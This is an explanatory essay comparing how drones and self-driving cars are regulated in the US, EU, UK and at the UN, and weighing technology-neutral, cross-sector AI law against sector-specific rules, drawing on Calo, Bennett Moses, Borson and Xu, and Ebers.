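# Drone rules, self-driving car rules and the case for technology-neutral AI law

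## Drones, self-driving cars and technology-neutral law

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and a self-driving car is a road vehicle that can drive itself for all or part of a journey. Both use sensors and software to do work that a human pilot or driver used to do, and both can hurt bystanders who did not agree to the risk. Governments nonetheless regulate them separately. Aviation authorities write the rules for drones, and vehicle and road authorities write the rules for cars. Both sets of rules also differ between the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China.

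Some lawyers and policymakers prefer technology-neutral law, which regulates what a technology does or causes without naming a particular technology. A related choice is between cross-sector ("horizontal") law, which applies across industries, and sector ("vertical") law, which covers one industry or product and is applied by that industry's regulator. Drones and self-driving cars are a useful test of these ideas because they raise similar questions about machines that act without a human at the controls. Can one law govern every kind of autonomous system? How far does the answer for drones and cars apply to artificial intelligence in general, including general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products?

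### Automation and autonomy

Not every drone is autonomous. *Frequently Used Terms*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, defines unmanned aircraft to include both those that take every command from a person on the ground and those that fly a pre-programmed route without intervention. The remote pilot is the person outside the drone who can intervene in its flight and is legally responsible for it. Drone law often refers to flights "beyond visual line of sight", in which the remote pilot cannot see the aircraft.

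Car regulators focus mainly on the automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a draft UN text in which an active system carries out all the tactical and operational functions of driving, including deciding when to change lane, steering and braking. Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. If heavy rain or a broken sensor prevents the car from continuing, the system should reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as a controlled stop.

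Engineers grade driving automation by how much the human still has to do. According to The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024), drivers at Level 2 must keep watching the traffic. At Level 3 the system drives, but the person in the driver's seat must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to intervene quickly, at least in limited areas, and Level 5 vehicles are fully autonomous. Human supervision therefore decreases gradually, and most of the legal difficulty starts at Level 3.

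Aviation law defines autonomy differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's main law on flying drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also considers what the drone can do. In its *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), an automatic drone follows a route its operator set beforehand and needs a remote pilot to deal with unexpected events, whereas an autonomous drone uses AI to handle unforeseen emergencies.

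These two criteria can give different results, as Shively (2017) showed with the example of a lost radio link in *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft. ICAO's manual described an autonomous operation as one without pilot intervention in managing the flight, and it placed autonomous aircraft outside its scope. But when the link fails, no pilot can intervene in any drone, however simple. Read literally, the manual therefore excluded flights with a lost link, even though six of its chapters discussed them. Shively's working group proposed also considering the software. A deterministic system, which always produces the same output from the same input, stays "automated" whether or not the link works. The group reserved "autonomy" for nondeterministic systems, whose behaviour designers cannot reliably predict, and only where no pilot can step in.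 It also warned against applying one label to a whole aircraft, since a drone may navigate automatically while its pilot handles communication, or cruise automatically after a manual take-off.

A Level 4 car may have a passenger who could grab the wheel, but engineers still put it near the top of their automation scale because nobody has to. Under the EU's drone definition, a flight in which someone can intervene would not be an autonomous operation. American small-drone rules also assume an available human. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, even a completely pre-programmed flight requires a remote pilot who can take direct command, because that person is responsible for avoiding collisions and giving way. This assumption has its roots in earlier civil aviation, which was based on the idea of a pilot inside the aircraft until drones arrived, according to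 ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*.

### Who regulates what

Six sets of institutions matter most for the two machines:

- ICAO sets international aviation standards, which its member states then carry into national law.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, pilots and airspace in the United States. Congress first charged it with integrating drones into that airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*.
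- EASA drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft designs, while national authorities issue most drone permissions.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes US safety standards for new vehicles and can order recalls.
- The US states license drivers, register vehicles, and decide whether and how driverless cars may use their roads.
- The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is where governments agree common vehicle standards. It adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

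In the United States, one federal agency regulates drones, their pilots and the airspace they fly in. But for cars, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the fifty states regulate the driving, a division that was clear until vehicles began to drive themselves.

### How a machine gets permission

Regulators have several ways of letting a product into use, and they differ in who does the checking, when, and what exactly gets checked.

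European countries regulate cars through type approval, in which a regulator examines and approves a product's design before the maker can sell it. The United States uses self-certification for cars. The maker declares that its product meets the standards, and the regulator checks afterwards, with recalls as the main sanction. American drone law also uses self-certification. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines a "declaration of compliance" as a record submitted to the FAA certifying that a small drone conforms to the requirements of its category.

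The UN vehicle forum has to serve both countries that formally approve vehicles and countries that rely on self-certification. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists a UN regulation for the formal approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The forum also produced a Global Technical Regulation, a form of agreement that countries with self-certification can use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Sidley, describes the draft's central idea as a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

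An exemption lets a maker depart from a standard that its product cannot meet. The standard may assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel fails it for reasons unrelated to safety. The maker must persuade the regulator that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and the regulator usually limits how many vehicles the exemption covers or how long it lasts. Exemptions are quicker than rewriting the standard, but they are poorly suited to mass production.

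Operational authorisation, the usual route for riskier drone flights, is permission for a particular kind of flight after an assessment of its risk. Under the EU regulation, the operator describes the planned flight, assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and proposes ways to reduce it, such as keeping people out of the area below, restricting the hours of flight or using a better-trained crew. The national authority grants permission if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A small drone that needs no prior permission when its pilot keeps it in sight over an empty field will generally need an authorisation, or a declaration under a standard scenario, to fly out of sight, even though the drone itself is unchanged. Operational authorisation therefore applies to a use, whereas type approval and self-certification apply to a product. Anyone drafting a single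 law for drones and self-driving cars has to decide which to regulate.

### Three senses of technology neutrality

Technology neutrality became an official principle in European telecommunications. Before 2002, telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules, according to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015). The EU's 2002 framework applied the same competition-law test to all of them. The phrase then spread to other fields, and its meaning broadened. *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that advocates used the phrase in several different senses, three of which are worth distinguishing.

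A law can be neutral about aims, so that it protects the same interest to the same degree whichever technology threatens it. A pedestrian would then be owed as much protection from a falling drone as from a swerving car. *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* (2013) argues that lawmakers sometimes need a technology-specific rule to achieve this neutrality, because a particular design may threaten a right that the general rule fails to protect. The paper calls this the "compensation objective" and illustrates it with the EU's 2009 directive on internet cookies.

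A law can also be neutral between rival products. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) argue that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. A rule that required every self-driving car to carry laser sensors would breach this principle by penalising makers who rely on cameras. Regulators can usually avoid the problem by setting a performance standard, which specifies the result and leaves the method open, instead of a design standard, which prescribes the component. A law can be neutral in this sense while covering only one sector. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety engineer Siddartha Khastgir praises the UN car rules as "technology neutral". They may be neutral between automated driving systems, but they do not apply to aircraft.

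Finally, a law can be neutral over time, meaning that its wording is general enough to still apply as technology changes. This has obvious appeal for AI, and *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025) examines the EU's AI Act from this angle. But general wording is also vaguer. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, concluded that legislation should abstract from concrete technologies enough to last, while still giving people sufficient legal certainty. The right balance depends on factors such as the rule's goal and how quickly the technology is changing.

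None of these senses is quite the same as cross-sector scope, although people often confuse them. The AI Act applies across many industries, yet it names a technology in its title. A law on "autonomous systems" would also cover many industries while singling out a type of technology. *The Law of the European Horse* (De Conca, 2025) retells an old objection to organising law in this way. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a "law of cyberspace" by comparing it to a "law of the horse". Many cases concern horse sales, horse kicks and horse races, he argued, but a course that collected them would miss the general principles of contract and injury law that explain them. Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that the internet did deserve separate study, because its software regulates behaviour much as law does, and that studying this taught something about law in general.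 They were arguing about what law schools should teach, so the exchange doesn't settle how statutes should be written. But Easterbrook's objection might also apply to a law of autonomous systems, because cases that involve autonomy might have little else in common that a regulator needs to know.

### Scope and strictness

The number of industries a law covers doesn't determine how strict it is. A single law for every autonomous machine could impose far fewer requirements than a law for drones alone. Strictness can also vary widely within one law. The EU drone regulation requires no prior permission in its "open" category, normally requires an authorisation or a declaration in its "specific" category, and requires certification of both the aircraft and the operator in its "certified" category.

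In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) treat the strictness of a rule as a separate design decision. They argue that very weak rules can impose paperwork without changing anyone's behaviour, while very strict ones can drive firms out of the market. They think the best results come from setting ambitious goals and letting firms choose how to meet them. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the subject, supported the project, though Meyers and de Streel take sole responsibility for the views.

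Distinguishing a law's scope from its strictness helps in reading the debate, because a firm that campaigns against a cross-sector law may be objecting to the burden it expects rather than to the law's breadth. But the two are partly linked. Maxwell and Bourreau warn that a broadly worded, neutral rule lets regulators move into new markets before there is evidence of a lasting problem. They also report that companies may put off investment when they are unsure whether a rule applies.

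### Four tests of a cross-sector rule

One law can cover almost any two machines if it is general enough, so a cross-sector rule isn't workable just because it exists. Four tests of workability seem reasonable.

A technology-neutral rule has to cover both drones and self-driving cars, which the definitions above make difficult. A rule for machines in which no human can intervene would miss most drones, whose remote pilots must be able to step in, and would probably miss a Level 4 car with a steering wheel and a passenger. A rule for machines that perform a whole task by themselves while switched on would cover them better. It could cover both without imposing identical duties. Maxwell and Bourreau note that when European regulators applied their single telecoms test, they left retail mobile services mostly free of economic regulation but regulated the dominant fixed-line companies heavily.

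The rule also has to be specific enough to check. "Operate safely" applies equally well to a drone and a car, but gives an inspector nothing to measure. "Stop in a controlled way when you cannot continue" works much better for a car, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air. Koops suggests multi-level legislation as one solution, with abstract duties at the top and concrete rules beneath that legislators review periodically. This is sensible, but if everything an inspector uses is in one annex for aircraft and another for cars, it is hard to say that one law governs both.

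A technology-neutral law needs an authority that can enforce it. Neutral laws tend to favour performance standards, which can cost regulators more to verify than a check for a required part. Maxwell and Bourreau say such standards may be inappropriate where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is high, as in nuclear power plants. They also give an example of a general rule that helps the regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission can apply its ban on unfair and deceptive practices to new technologies without fear of overstepping its jurisdiction. But checking whether an advertisement misleads is a different job from checking flight-control software, and a single enforcer for drones and self-driving cars would need engineers from both industries.

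The last test is whether lawmakers leave the rule in place. A rule that passes the other three tests can still fail this one after a change of government or a campaign by one industry. Lawmakers can update the rule as long as it still covers both drones and self-driving cars, but it fails if they repeal it or exempt either one. An exemption can also come before a law is passed, as when EU lawmakers left cars and drones outside most of the AI Act's requirements.

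## The case for one law covering all autonomous systems

Supporters of a single law focus on the machines rather than the industries that use them. A delivery drone and a driverless taxi belong to different businesses, but in both, software decides how a heavy object moves near people. Supporters think this similarity matters more for the law than whether the object flies.

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), by the American law professor Ryan Calo and published by the think tank Brookings, sets out much of the argument for a single law. Drones and driverless cars are among its main examples. Calo proposed a shared body of experts rather than a single statute, but most of the reasons for such a body also support a single statute.

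### Problems the machines share

Outsiders often cannot tell why a machine's software did what it did. When Toyota customers alleged that their cars had sped up without warning, Congress told the US Department of Transportation to look for electronic causes. The car regulator, NHTSA, lacked the expertise to separate the software's role from the hardware's, so it asked NASA, which cleared Toyota's software in February 2011. Calo thinks NASA's engineers can help occasionally but not routinely, and driverless cars use far more complex software than a 2010 sedan.

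Some software is also designed to behave in useful ways that its operators cannot anticipate, which Calo calls "emergent behavior". Amazon bought the warehouse robot company Kiva Systems because its software doesn't organise a warehouse the way a person would. But criminal and injury law usually base blame on what someone intended or could have foreseen. Calo gives the example of a bot by the artist Darius Kazemi that buys random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where Kazemi lives, prosecutors would struggle under the many statutes that require intent.

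The stakes are higher when such a system can physically injure people. Calo warns of "victims without perpetrators", people who are hurt by a robot and have nobody to hold responsible. Firms might then overuse risky robots because they don't pay for the harm, or avoid helpful ones because they fear unlimited liability.

The argument from emergent behaviour is strongest for systems that learn or whose designers can't predict their behaviour. It is weaker for a drone that follows a fixed route using deterministic software, because a court can ask who set the route. A law based on this argument would therefore exclude many drones and include some software with no physical body, such as the stock-trading algorithms that Calo also discusses.

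### Gaps between agencies

Calo described American robot policy as "hopelessly piecemeal". Drones rarely came up in discussions of driverless cars, even though both raise safety and privacy questions and make the public uneasy. As a result, agencies and legislatures made avoidable mistakes. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence replaces a human operator in any way. This definition covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, so the state had to repeal and replace it.

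The FAA, by contrast, regarded itself as a safety agency and began to consider the effect of drones on privacy only after heavy outside pressure. Some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration had approved surgical robots too quickly by treating them like ordinary keyhole surgery. If a robot fails during an operation, the patient stays under anaesthetic for longer while the surgeons switch to working by hand.

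Separate rules can also give people unequal protection from the same risk. American drone privacy laws usually borrowed the FAA's definition of an unmanned aircraft, so, as Calo points out, they didn't cover robots that climb walls, cameras that police can throw into a building, or birds carrying cameras. Someone filmed through a bedroom window loses the same privacy whichever device is used, so a law protecting people from covert filming would treat them more fairly than a law about drones.

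One law can set different duties for different machines, as the EU's telecoms rules showed. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) takes neutrality to mean treating technologies alike unless a relevant difference justifies doing otherwise. She suggests, for example, that lawmakers might restrict junk faxes more tightly than junk email because the costs differ. A single law for autonomous systems could likewise demand more of a passenger aircraft than of a toy drone, as long as the reason was the aircraft's greater danger rather than its label.

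The remaining problem is that agencies duplicate each other's work. By 2014 the Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years studying "cognitive" radios, which choose their own frequency and could interfere with emergency services. The Securities and Exchange Commission had studied high-speed trading for years. Calo thought one agency with deep knowledge of unpredictable software could help both, and could also advise aviation and road regulators. This is a good argument for sharing engineers, but agencies could do that without sharing the same rules.

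### Calo's robotics commission

Calo's proposed Federal Robotics Commission would have had a small staff of engineers and specialists in human-computer interaction working beside lawyers and policy experts. It would have funded basic research, advised agencies and legislators, brought together interested groups, and filed briefs in court cases in which complex software was a central issue. The precedents were agencies Congress had created for particular technologies, such as the Federal Radio Commission, which became the Federal Communications Commission.

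Calo said he did not want the commission to enforce anything at first, and thought a general enforcement regime would be "highly undesirable" so early in the technology's development. His position addresses critics' fear that regulators would stifle a young industry. Calo also noted that Google had lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, presumably because it preferred clear rules to legal uncertainty.

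Calo's paper drew a mixed response. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) criticized it for ignoring existing coordination, including the National Robotics Initiative and two congressional caucuses. Calo had considered some existing bodies, such as the White House science office and the national standards institute, and accepted that they could hold robotics expertise. But Calo expected that spreading it across agencies would make less sense as robots became more important, and that a body set up to advise on standards would be awkwardly placed to advise everyone on all subjects.

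Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that an advisory body would stay advisory. Calo's own paper gives this doubt some support by describing the commission as the "kernel" of an agency that could eventually regulate the technology "in earnest". Someone who wants a single law for all autonomous systems might sensibly build the expertise first, but the prospect of a regulator also gives critics of such a law a reason to oppose the commission.

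Congress has since considered a narrower version. Rep. Jennifer McClellan's office (2026) announced the National Commission on Robotics Act in February. The bill would have the Department of Commerce set up a temporary commission of 18 experts to assess American competitiveness in robotics and recommend policies. Four senators introduced a Senate version in June, according to Sen. John Hickenlooper's office (2026), which cited American dependence on foreign-made robots. The sponsors share Calo's view that robotics deserves attention as a single field, but their main concern is industrial strength. A temporary commission also wouldn't provide the lasting expertise that Calo wanted.

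### The 2016 convergence forecast

Two years after Calo's paper, American rules for drones and cars seemed to be converging without a common statute. *U.S. Department of Robots?* (2016), a commentary from the law firm Wiley, first described how they had differed. The federal government approved new aircraft designs in advance and overrode most local rules, whereas carmakers certified their own vehicles and states set traffic laws.

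In August 2016 new FAA rules for certain small drones took effect. Operators now needed only a certificate that was easier to get than a traditional pilot's licence, and the drones no longer needed type certification. In September the Department of Transportation issued guidelines for driverless cars, under which federal rather than state rules would govern a vehicle whenever it was driving itself. The department also suggested that it might ask Congress for power to approve some new car technologies before sale. Aviation and car regulation were becoming more alike.

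Wiley's lawyers thought further convergence made sense because self-operating vehicles raise similar issues on the ground and in the air. But they cautioned that small drones were only one part of the drone market, that fully autonomous aircraft raised problems of their own, that states might resist losing control over driving, and that cars meet far more obstacles than aircraft do.

If the forecast were right, it would give supporters of a single law useful evidence, since two agencies with opposite traditions would have reached similar answers in response to similar machines. However, the September guidelines were policy guidance, which a later administration can withdraw much more easily than a statute. The two sets of rules could also become similar and still remain separate.

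### Rules that name a technology

The other main argument is that a rule that names a machine may become outdated when the machine changes. Bennett Moses gives the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. Legislators wrote it with digital tape in mind, so it did nothing about the far larger amount of copying that later took place over the internet. Traffic law similarly assumes that cars stay on the ground, so it limits their speed but not their altitude.

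Bennett Moses identifies four problems that new technology can cause for the law:

- Society may need new rules to ban, restrict or encourage an activity that was not possible before.
- Lawyers may be unsure how an existing rule applies.
- A rule may cover too much or too little, because its drafters didn't foresee the new case.
- The reason for a rule may disappear.

Barbed wire defeated the purpose of some fencing laws. Some American states once let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Legislators meant these laws to keep the range open, but they no longer did so once wire made fencing cheap.

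Technology-neutral drafting can reduce these problems, but Bennett Moses shows why it can't remove them. A rule might require every vehicle to have anti-lock brakes. A better rule would require a car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road, leaving the method to the manufacturer. But a future car that bounced harmlessly off obstacles might fail this test while being perfectly safe. Lawmakers could write a still more general rule requiring cars to avoid harmful collisions, and eventually arrive at "All must act so as to preserve human life". That rule would never go out of date, but it would be too general to lead manufacturers to design safer cars.

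She advises basing a rule on the broadest goal that still works in practice. A supporter of one law for drones and cars therefore has to find a goal that is broad enough for both and specific enough to guide an engineer. Stopping distance is too narrow, since some drones can't stop in the air. Avoiding harmful collisions might be broad enough, but it would still need separate definitions for a runway approach and a school crossing.

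Bennett Moses would give this job to an expert agency, which would write the concrete layer of what Koops calls multi-level legislation and update it as technology changes. Courts would interpret the law according to its purpose, and law reform bodies would look for gaps. She therefore regards neutrality as a property of a whole legal system rather than of any one statute. Part of her plan relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. An American agency working under a very general robot law would now have less freedom to decide what the law means.

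Other theorists also attached conditions. Koops tested the principle on electronic signatures, the constitutional secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices in cybercrime. His criteria include a rule's goal, the pace of technological change, how urgently people need legal certainty and how much room there is to interpret the rule. These criteria conflict for drones and driverless cars. The technology changes quickly, which favours general wording, but injured people and insurers need to know now who is responsible. Reed questioned whether neutrality achieves what legislators want. Puhakainen and Väyrynen (2021) reviewed the literature in *The benefits and challenges of technology neutral regulation* and found four benefits and seven challenges.

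General performance standards can be difficult for small companies, which may not know what equipment would satisfy them. Maxwell and Bourreau report that some regulations address this by listing examples of technologies that comply. A common law could partly solve the problem in the same way, with guidance for each kind of machine, although the lists would need updating.

Some people accept the argument against technology-specific rules but don't want a new statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new inventions, from the printing press to ChatGPT, provoke fear and then hasty laws, which protect established firms and soon become brittle. It prefers the general principles of the common law, which judges develop case by case. These principles are flexible, but if Calo is right, unpredictable machines make it hard to apply the ideas of intent and foreseeability that judges rely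 on. Judges also usually act after someone has been hurt, whereas aviation regulators try to check an aircraft before anyone is.

### From AI to all technology

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law of this kind, although it leaves cars and drones outside most of its requirements. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, Atte Ojanen examined nine policy documents to see whether neutrality made the Act more durable. He found that it partly did, since the Act's broad definition of AI makes it easier to include systems that don't exist yet. Ojanen also shares other scholars' concern that dealing with AI reactively, one field at a time, would treat the symptoms and miss risks that cut across fields.

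But neutrality nearly left a large gap in the law. The original proposal regulated uses of AI, and general-purpose models have no single use. When legislators proposed specific duties for these models, France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications, not the technology itself. Ojanen thinks the Act would have been badly outdated without the new duties, so departing from neutrality made it last longer. A law can therefore cover many industries better if it names a specific technology.

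Ojanen also worries that the Act sets general requirements but leaves the technical standards largely to European standards bodies, in which industry has a strong influence. This makes the law easier to update, but it moves decisions about acceptable risk away from elected politicians. Bennett Moses's proposed public agency would be more accountable, if governments were willing to pay for the engineers it would need.

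Deciding where a general law should stop is also difficult. The writer Cory Doctorow told Calo that he could think of no legal principle that would apply to robots but not to computers. Calo replied that robots act physically on the world, which the law already treats differently. A user whose word processor destroys a document usually can't sue for the lost work, but the doctrine that blocks the claim doesn't apply when a fault injures someone. This is a fair answer for drones and cars, but Doctorow's objection might also be a reason to make the law broader.

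*AI or More?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021), by Raimond Dufour and three co-authors, responds to the first draft of the AI Act by proposing a law that covers all current and future technology. The draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included statistical methods and search, which in their view covered virtually everything, even calculators. They argued that a narrower definition would soon be out of date. They proposed dropping "AI" altogether and renaming the law the "Technology Regulation". It would keep the Act's risk levels, so that harmless products faced few obligations.

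This would end arguments over whether a particular drone or car counts as AI. The EU instead replaced the list of techniques with a definition based on what a system does. The Dufour proposal shifts the difficulty to the risk levels, which alone would have to determine what the law covers. Officials would need to decide how dangerous a crop-spraying drone is compared with a driverless bus, and write requirements that an inspector could check on each. Dufour and his co-authors didn't try to do this in their short blog post.

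## The case for separate sector rules

Supporters of sector law do not want officials to have to compare crop-spraying drones with driverless buses. Aviation authorities already judge the dangers of aircraft, and vehicle authorities do the same for buses. Each could decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide before software replaces a pilot or driver.

This view has two main versions. One treats autonomy as a feature of a machine, like its brakes or wings, and leaves it to whoever regulates the machine. The other keeps some requirements common to all AI, such as human oversight and record-keeping, but has existing regulators apply them in their own industries.

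### Autonomy as part of the machine

Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, give the fullest defence of letting the regulator for each kind of machine also regulate its autonomy. They noticed that most research on governing autonomous systems paid little attention to the kind of system involved. Researchers had identified common problems, such as opaque software and biased data, and proposed common remedies, such as audits and disclosure. Engineers then tended to assume that autonomous planes, trains and cars would all face the same rules. Borson and Xu instead expect regulators to treat self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic software as a medical device.

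Their reason is path dependence, the tendency of new rules to follow the form of existing institutions and rules. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which stays dominant largely because it is already dominant. In government, officials who want a new approach have to learn it, pay for it and persuade others to adopt it. Adapting the old approach is easier, even when the result is worse.

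Borson and Xu predict what form the rules for a given machine will take by looking at three levels of its existing regulation, starting with who regulates it. Small units of government can respond to local needs but create a patchwork of rules, while larger ones produce uniform rules that are harder to change.

Next they ask what mechanism the regulator uses. It may rely on non-binding standards, the conditions insurers set, or tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from someone who acted unreasonably. It may also write design or performance standards, or require the maker to disclose information.

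The last level is enforcement. A regulator can publicise failures, accept a maker's self-certification or certify the product itself, and private individuals can sue.

These elements affect one another. For example, a court may use a voluntary engineering standard to decide whether a manufacturer was careless, and an agency may write the same standard into a binding rule.

Borson and Xu applied the framework to three American industries, with the following results:

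| | Aircraft | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The FAA, almost alone | Federal government for vehicles, states for drivers | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Mechanism | Design and performance standards, with non-binding guidance | Mostly design standards, plus state tort law and insurance | Requirements that increase with risk, up to clinical evidence |
| Enforcement | The FAA certifies the design, the production process and each aircraft | Makers certify their own vehicles, and injured people can sue | The FDA reviews riskier devices before sale |

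(One sentence in their paper has private auditors certifying American cars, but elsewhere they correctly describe self-certification.)

Regulators were handling autonomous aircraft, medical devices and cars through the same routes as conventional ones. The FAA based its proposed safety criteria for drones heavier than 55 pounds on its criteria for piloted aircraft, adding requirements for detecting other aircraft and for giving the remote pilot enough information to take control. The FDA approved IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in images, through a procedure it already used for new kinds of device. The Department of Transportation had set no binding standard for automated driving itself and relied on voluntary guidance, while California required insurance and reports of times when a human had to take back control.

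Europe offered a useful comparison because its institutions differ. A maker of diagnostic software needs the FDA's permission in the United States, but for the same software in Europe it usually deals with a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has accredited to check devices against EU standards. Borson and Xu found path dependence on both continents and became more confident in their approach.

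This evidence is qualitative, and they describe their judgments as "descriptive and predictive", not as formal proof. They also chose three industries with long-established regulators, where path dependence is most likely to appear, so an industry with no regulator would have been a harder test.

### A fail-safe rule for aircraft and cars

Almost everyone would want an autonomous machine to reach a safe state when something goes wrong. In their main case study, Borson and Xu ask what would happen to this requirement in two regulatory systems.

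For aircraft, they expected the FAA to set a performance standard as part of type certification. A drone might have to carry out a predetermined action automatically if it lost contact with its operator, as the FAA had already proposed for larger drones. The maker would choose the action but would have to show by tests, analysis or both that the system worked, as engine makers already do for their control systems. The FAA would probably also publish non-binding guidance describing one acceptable way to comply.

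For cars, the same requirement could take several forms. The Department of Transportation could prescribe equipment, such as a camera plus lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Or it could set a performance standard that allowed the automated driving system to operate only within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. In both cases, makers would probably certify their own vehicles.

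States could add their own rules. California already made manufacturers describe what a vehicle would do outside its operational design domain, such as handing control to the driver, reaching a minimal risk condition or moving out of the traffic lanes. It enforced this through the permits they needed to operate there. A court might also find a manufacturer negligent because its software failed to notice an inattentive driver, which federal crash investigators had identified as a cause of accidents. Federal law could override both the state rules and the court's decision.

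An aircraft engineer would discuss a fail-safe system with FAA specialists before anyone could sell the aircraft, while a car engineer might not learn whether a design was reasonable until a jury considered it after a crash.

The difference in enforcement is clearer than the difference in standards. Borson and Xu acknowledge that the federal car rule might also be a performance standard, so the two rules could end up quite similar. They also accept that fail-safe procedures, validation and disclosure of training data are sensible requirements for autonomous systems in general. The case study is good evidence against a single complete code for every machine, but much weaker evidence against a short general law that sets the aim and leaves the details to aviation and car regulators, as in Koops's multi-level legislation.

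### Which predictions have held

Borson and Xu's most successful prediction was about the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. They expected it to operate through private standards bodies, certifiers and national authorities, and they expected lawmakers to add its requirements to the existing system in heavily regulated fields such as aviation.

The European Union largely did this in 2026, when it amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but without interfering with existing aviation authorities or their procedures. The Omnibus also moved machinery from the AI Act's main requirements to a "sectoral approach".

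The UN car rules also fit the prediction. By 2022 the UN had a binding regulation on automated lane keeping, but its general principles for autonomous vehicles were still voluntary. When its vehicle forum later wrote formal rules for automated driving systems in general, it kept the old division between type approval and self-certification by writing a separate text for each.

American drone law fits the path-dependence argument less well. The FAA stopped requiring type certification for certain small drones in 2016, six years before the paper appeared, and it accepts makers' own declarations for some categories. So the agency that Borson and Xu present as a model of government certification had already adopted self-certification for some drones. But the FAA made that change itself, so path dependence seems to predict who will regulate a new machine better than how they will regulate it.

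Their forecasts for American cars are harder to assess. They said the Department of Transportation "could" adopt either design or performance standards, so almost any federal rule would fit the forecast.

Predicting sector rules is also different from recommending them. A supporter of one law for all autonomous systems could accept everything Borson and Xu say about path dependence and still conclude that governments should try harder to overcome it. Borson and Xu concede that adapting old rules can give poor results. At one point they move from saying that different institutions will regulate autonomy to saying that different institutions should, with little argument for the change.

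The best argument for the recommendation is that existing agencies already have inspectors, procedures and powers that a new body would take years to build. This argument is convincing when the technology changes gradually. For example, FAA staff who have long dealt with autopilots can probably extend the same methods to more autonomous equipment on crewed aircraft.

Borson and Xu think the approach works less well for inventions with no close precedent, and they describe three likely problems. Courts may have to apply general ideas such as negligence case by case, which leaves makers uncertain for years. Regulators may impose old rules that don't fit, such as requiring a human operator because earlier machines always had one. Newcomers may struggle to gain trust, since car regulators and software engineers can have very different ideas about the consequences of failure. To deal with rules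 that don't fit, Borson and Xu suggest "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised trials in which a firm can test a product without meeting every existing rule.

### Ebers's proposals for the AI Act

Supporters of the second version of sector regulation accept that AI needs some common rules, but want sector regulators to interpret these rules and fit them into existing law.

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) applies this idea to the AI Act. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, supports the Act's stated principle that greater risks should bring stricter rules, but he argues that the Act doesn't follow it consistently. Its risk categories are fixed in advance and rest on limited evidence, and lawmakers did not weigh benefits against risks as a separate step. Its definition of AI is so broad that a deterministic program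 used in a high-risk field may face the same requirements as a system that learns.

Ebers's other main complaint is that the AI Act applies on top of existing law. The Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, requires makers to allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, the ones subject to its detailed safety requirements, to log events automatically throughout their lives. A maker of an AI-controlled machine would have had to satisfy both. Both laws also require human oversight, but the details differ. The AI Act and the medical device rules define basic terms such as "importer" and "provider" differently, and neither has a clause deciding which prevails.

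Enforcement could overlap as well. Each member state chooses authorities for the AI Act, and may pick an existing body or create a new one, as Spain did. Two authorities might investigate the same conduct and, in the worst case, both impose fines.

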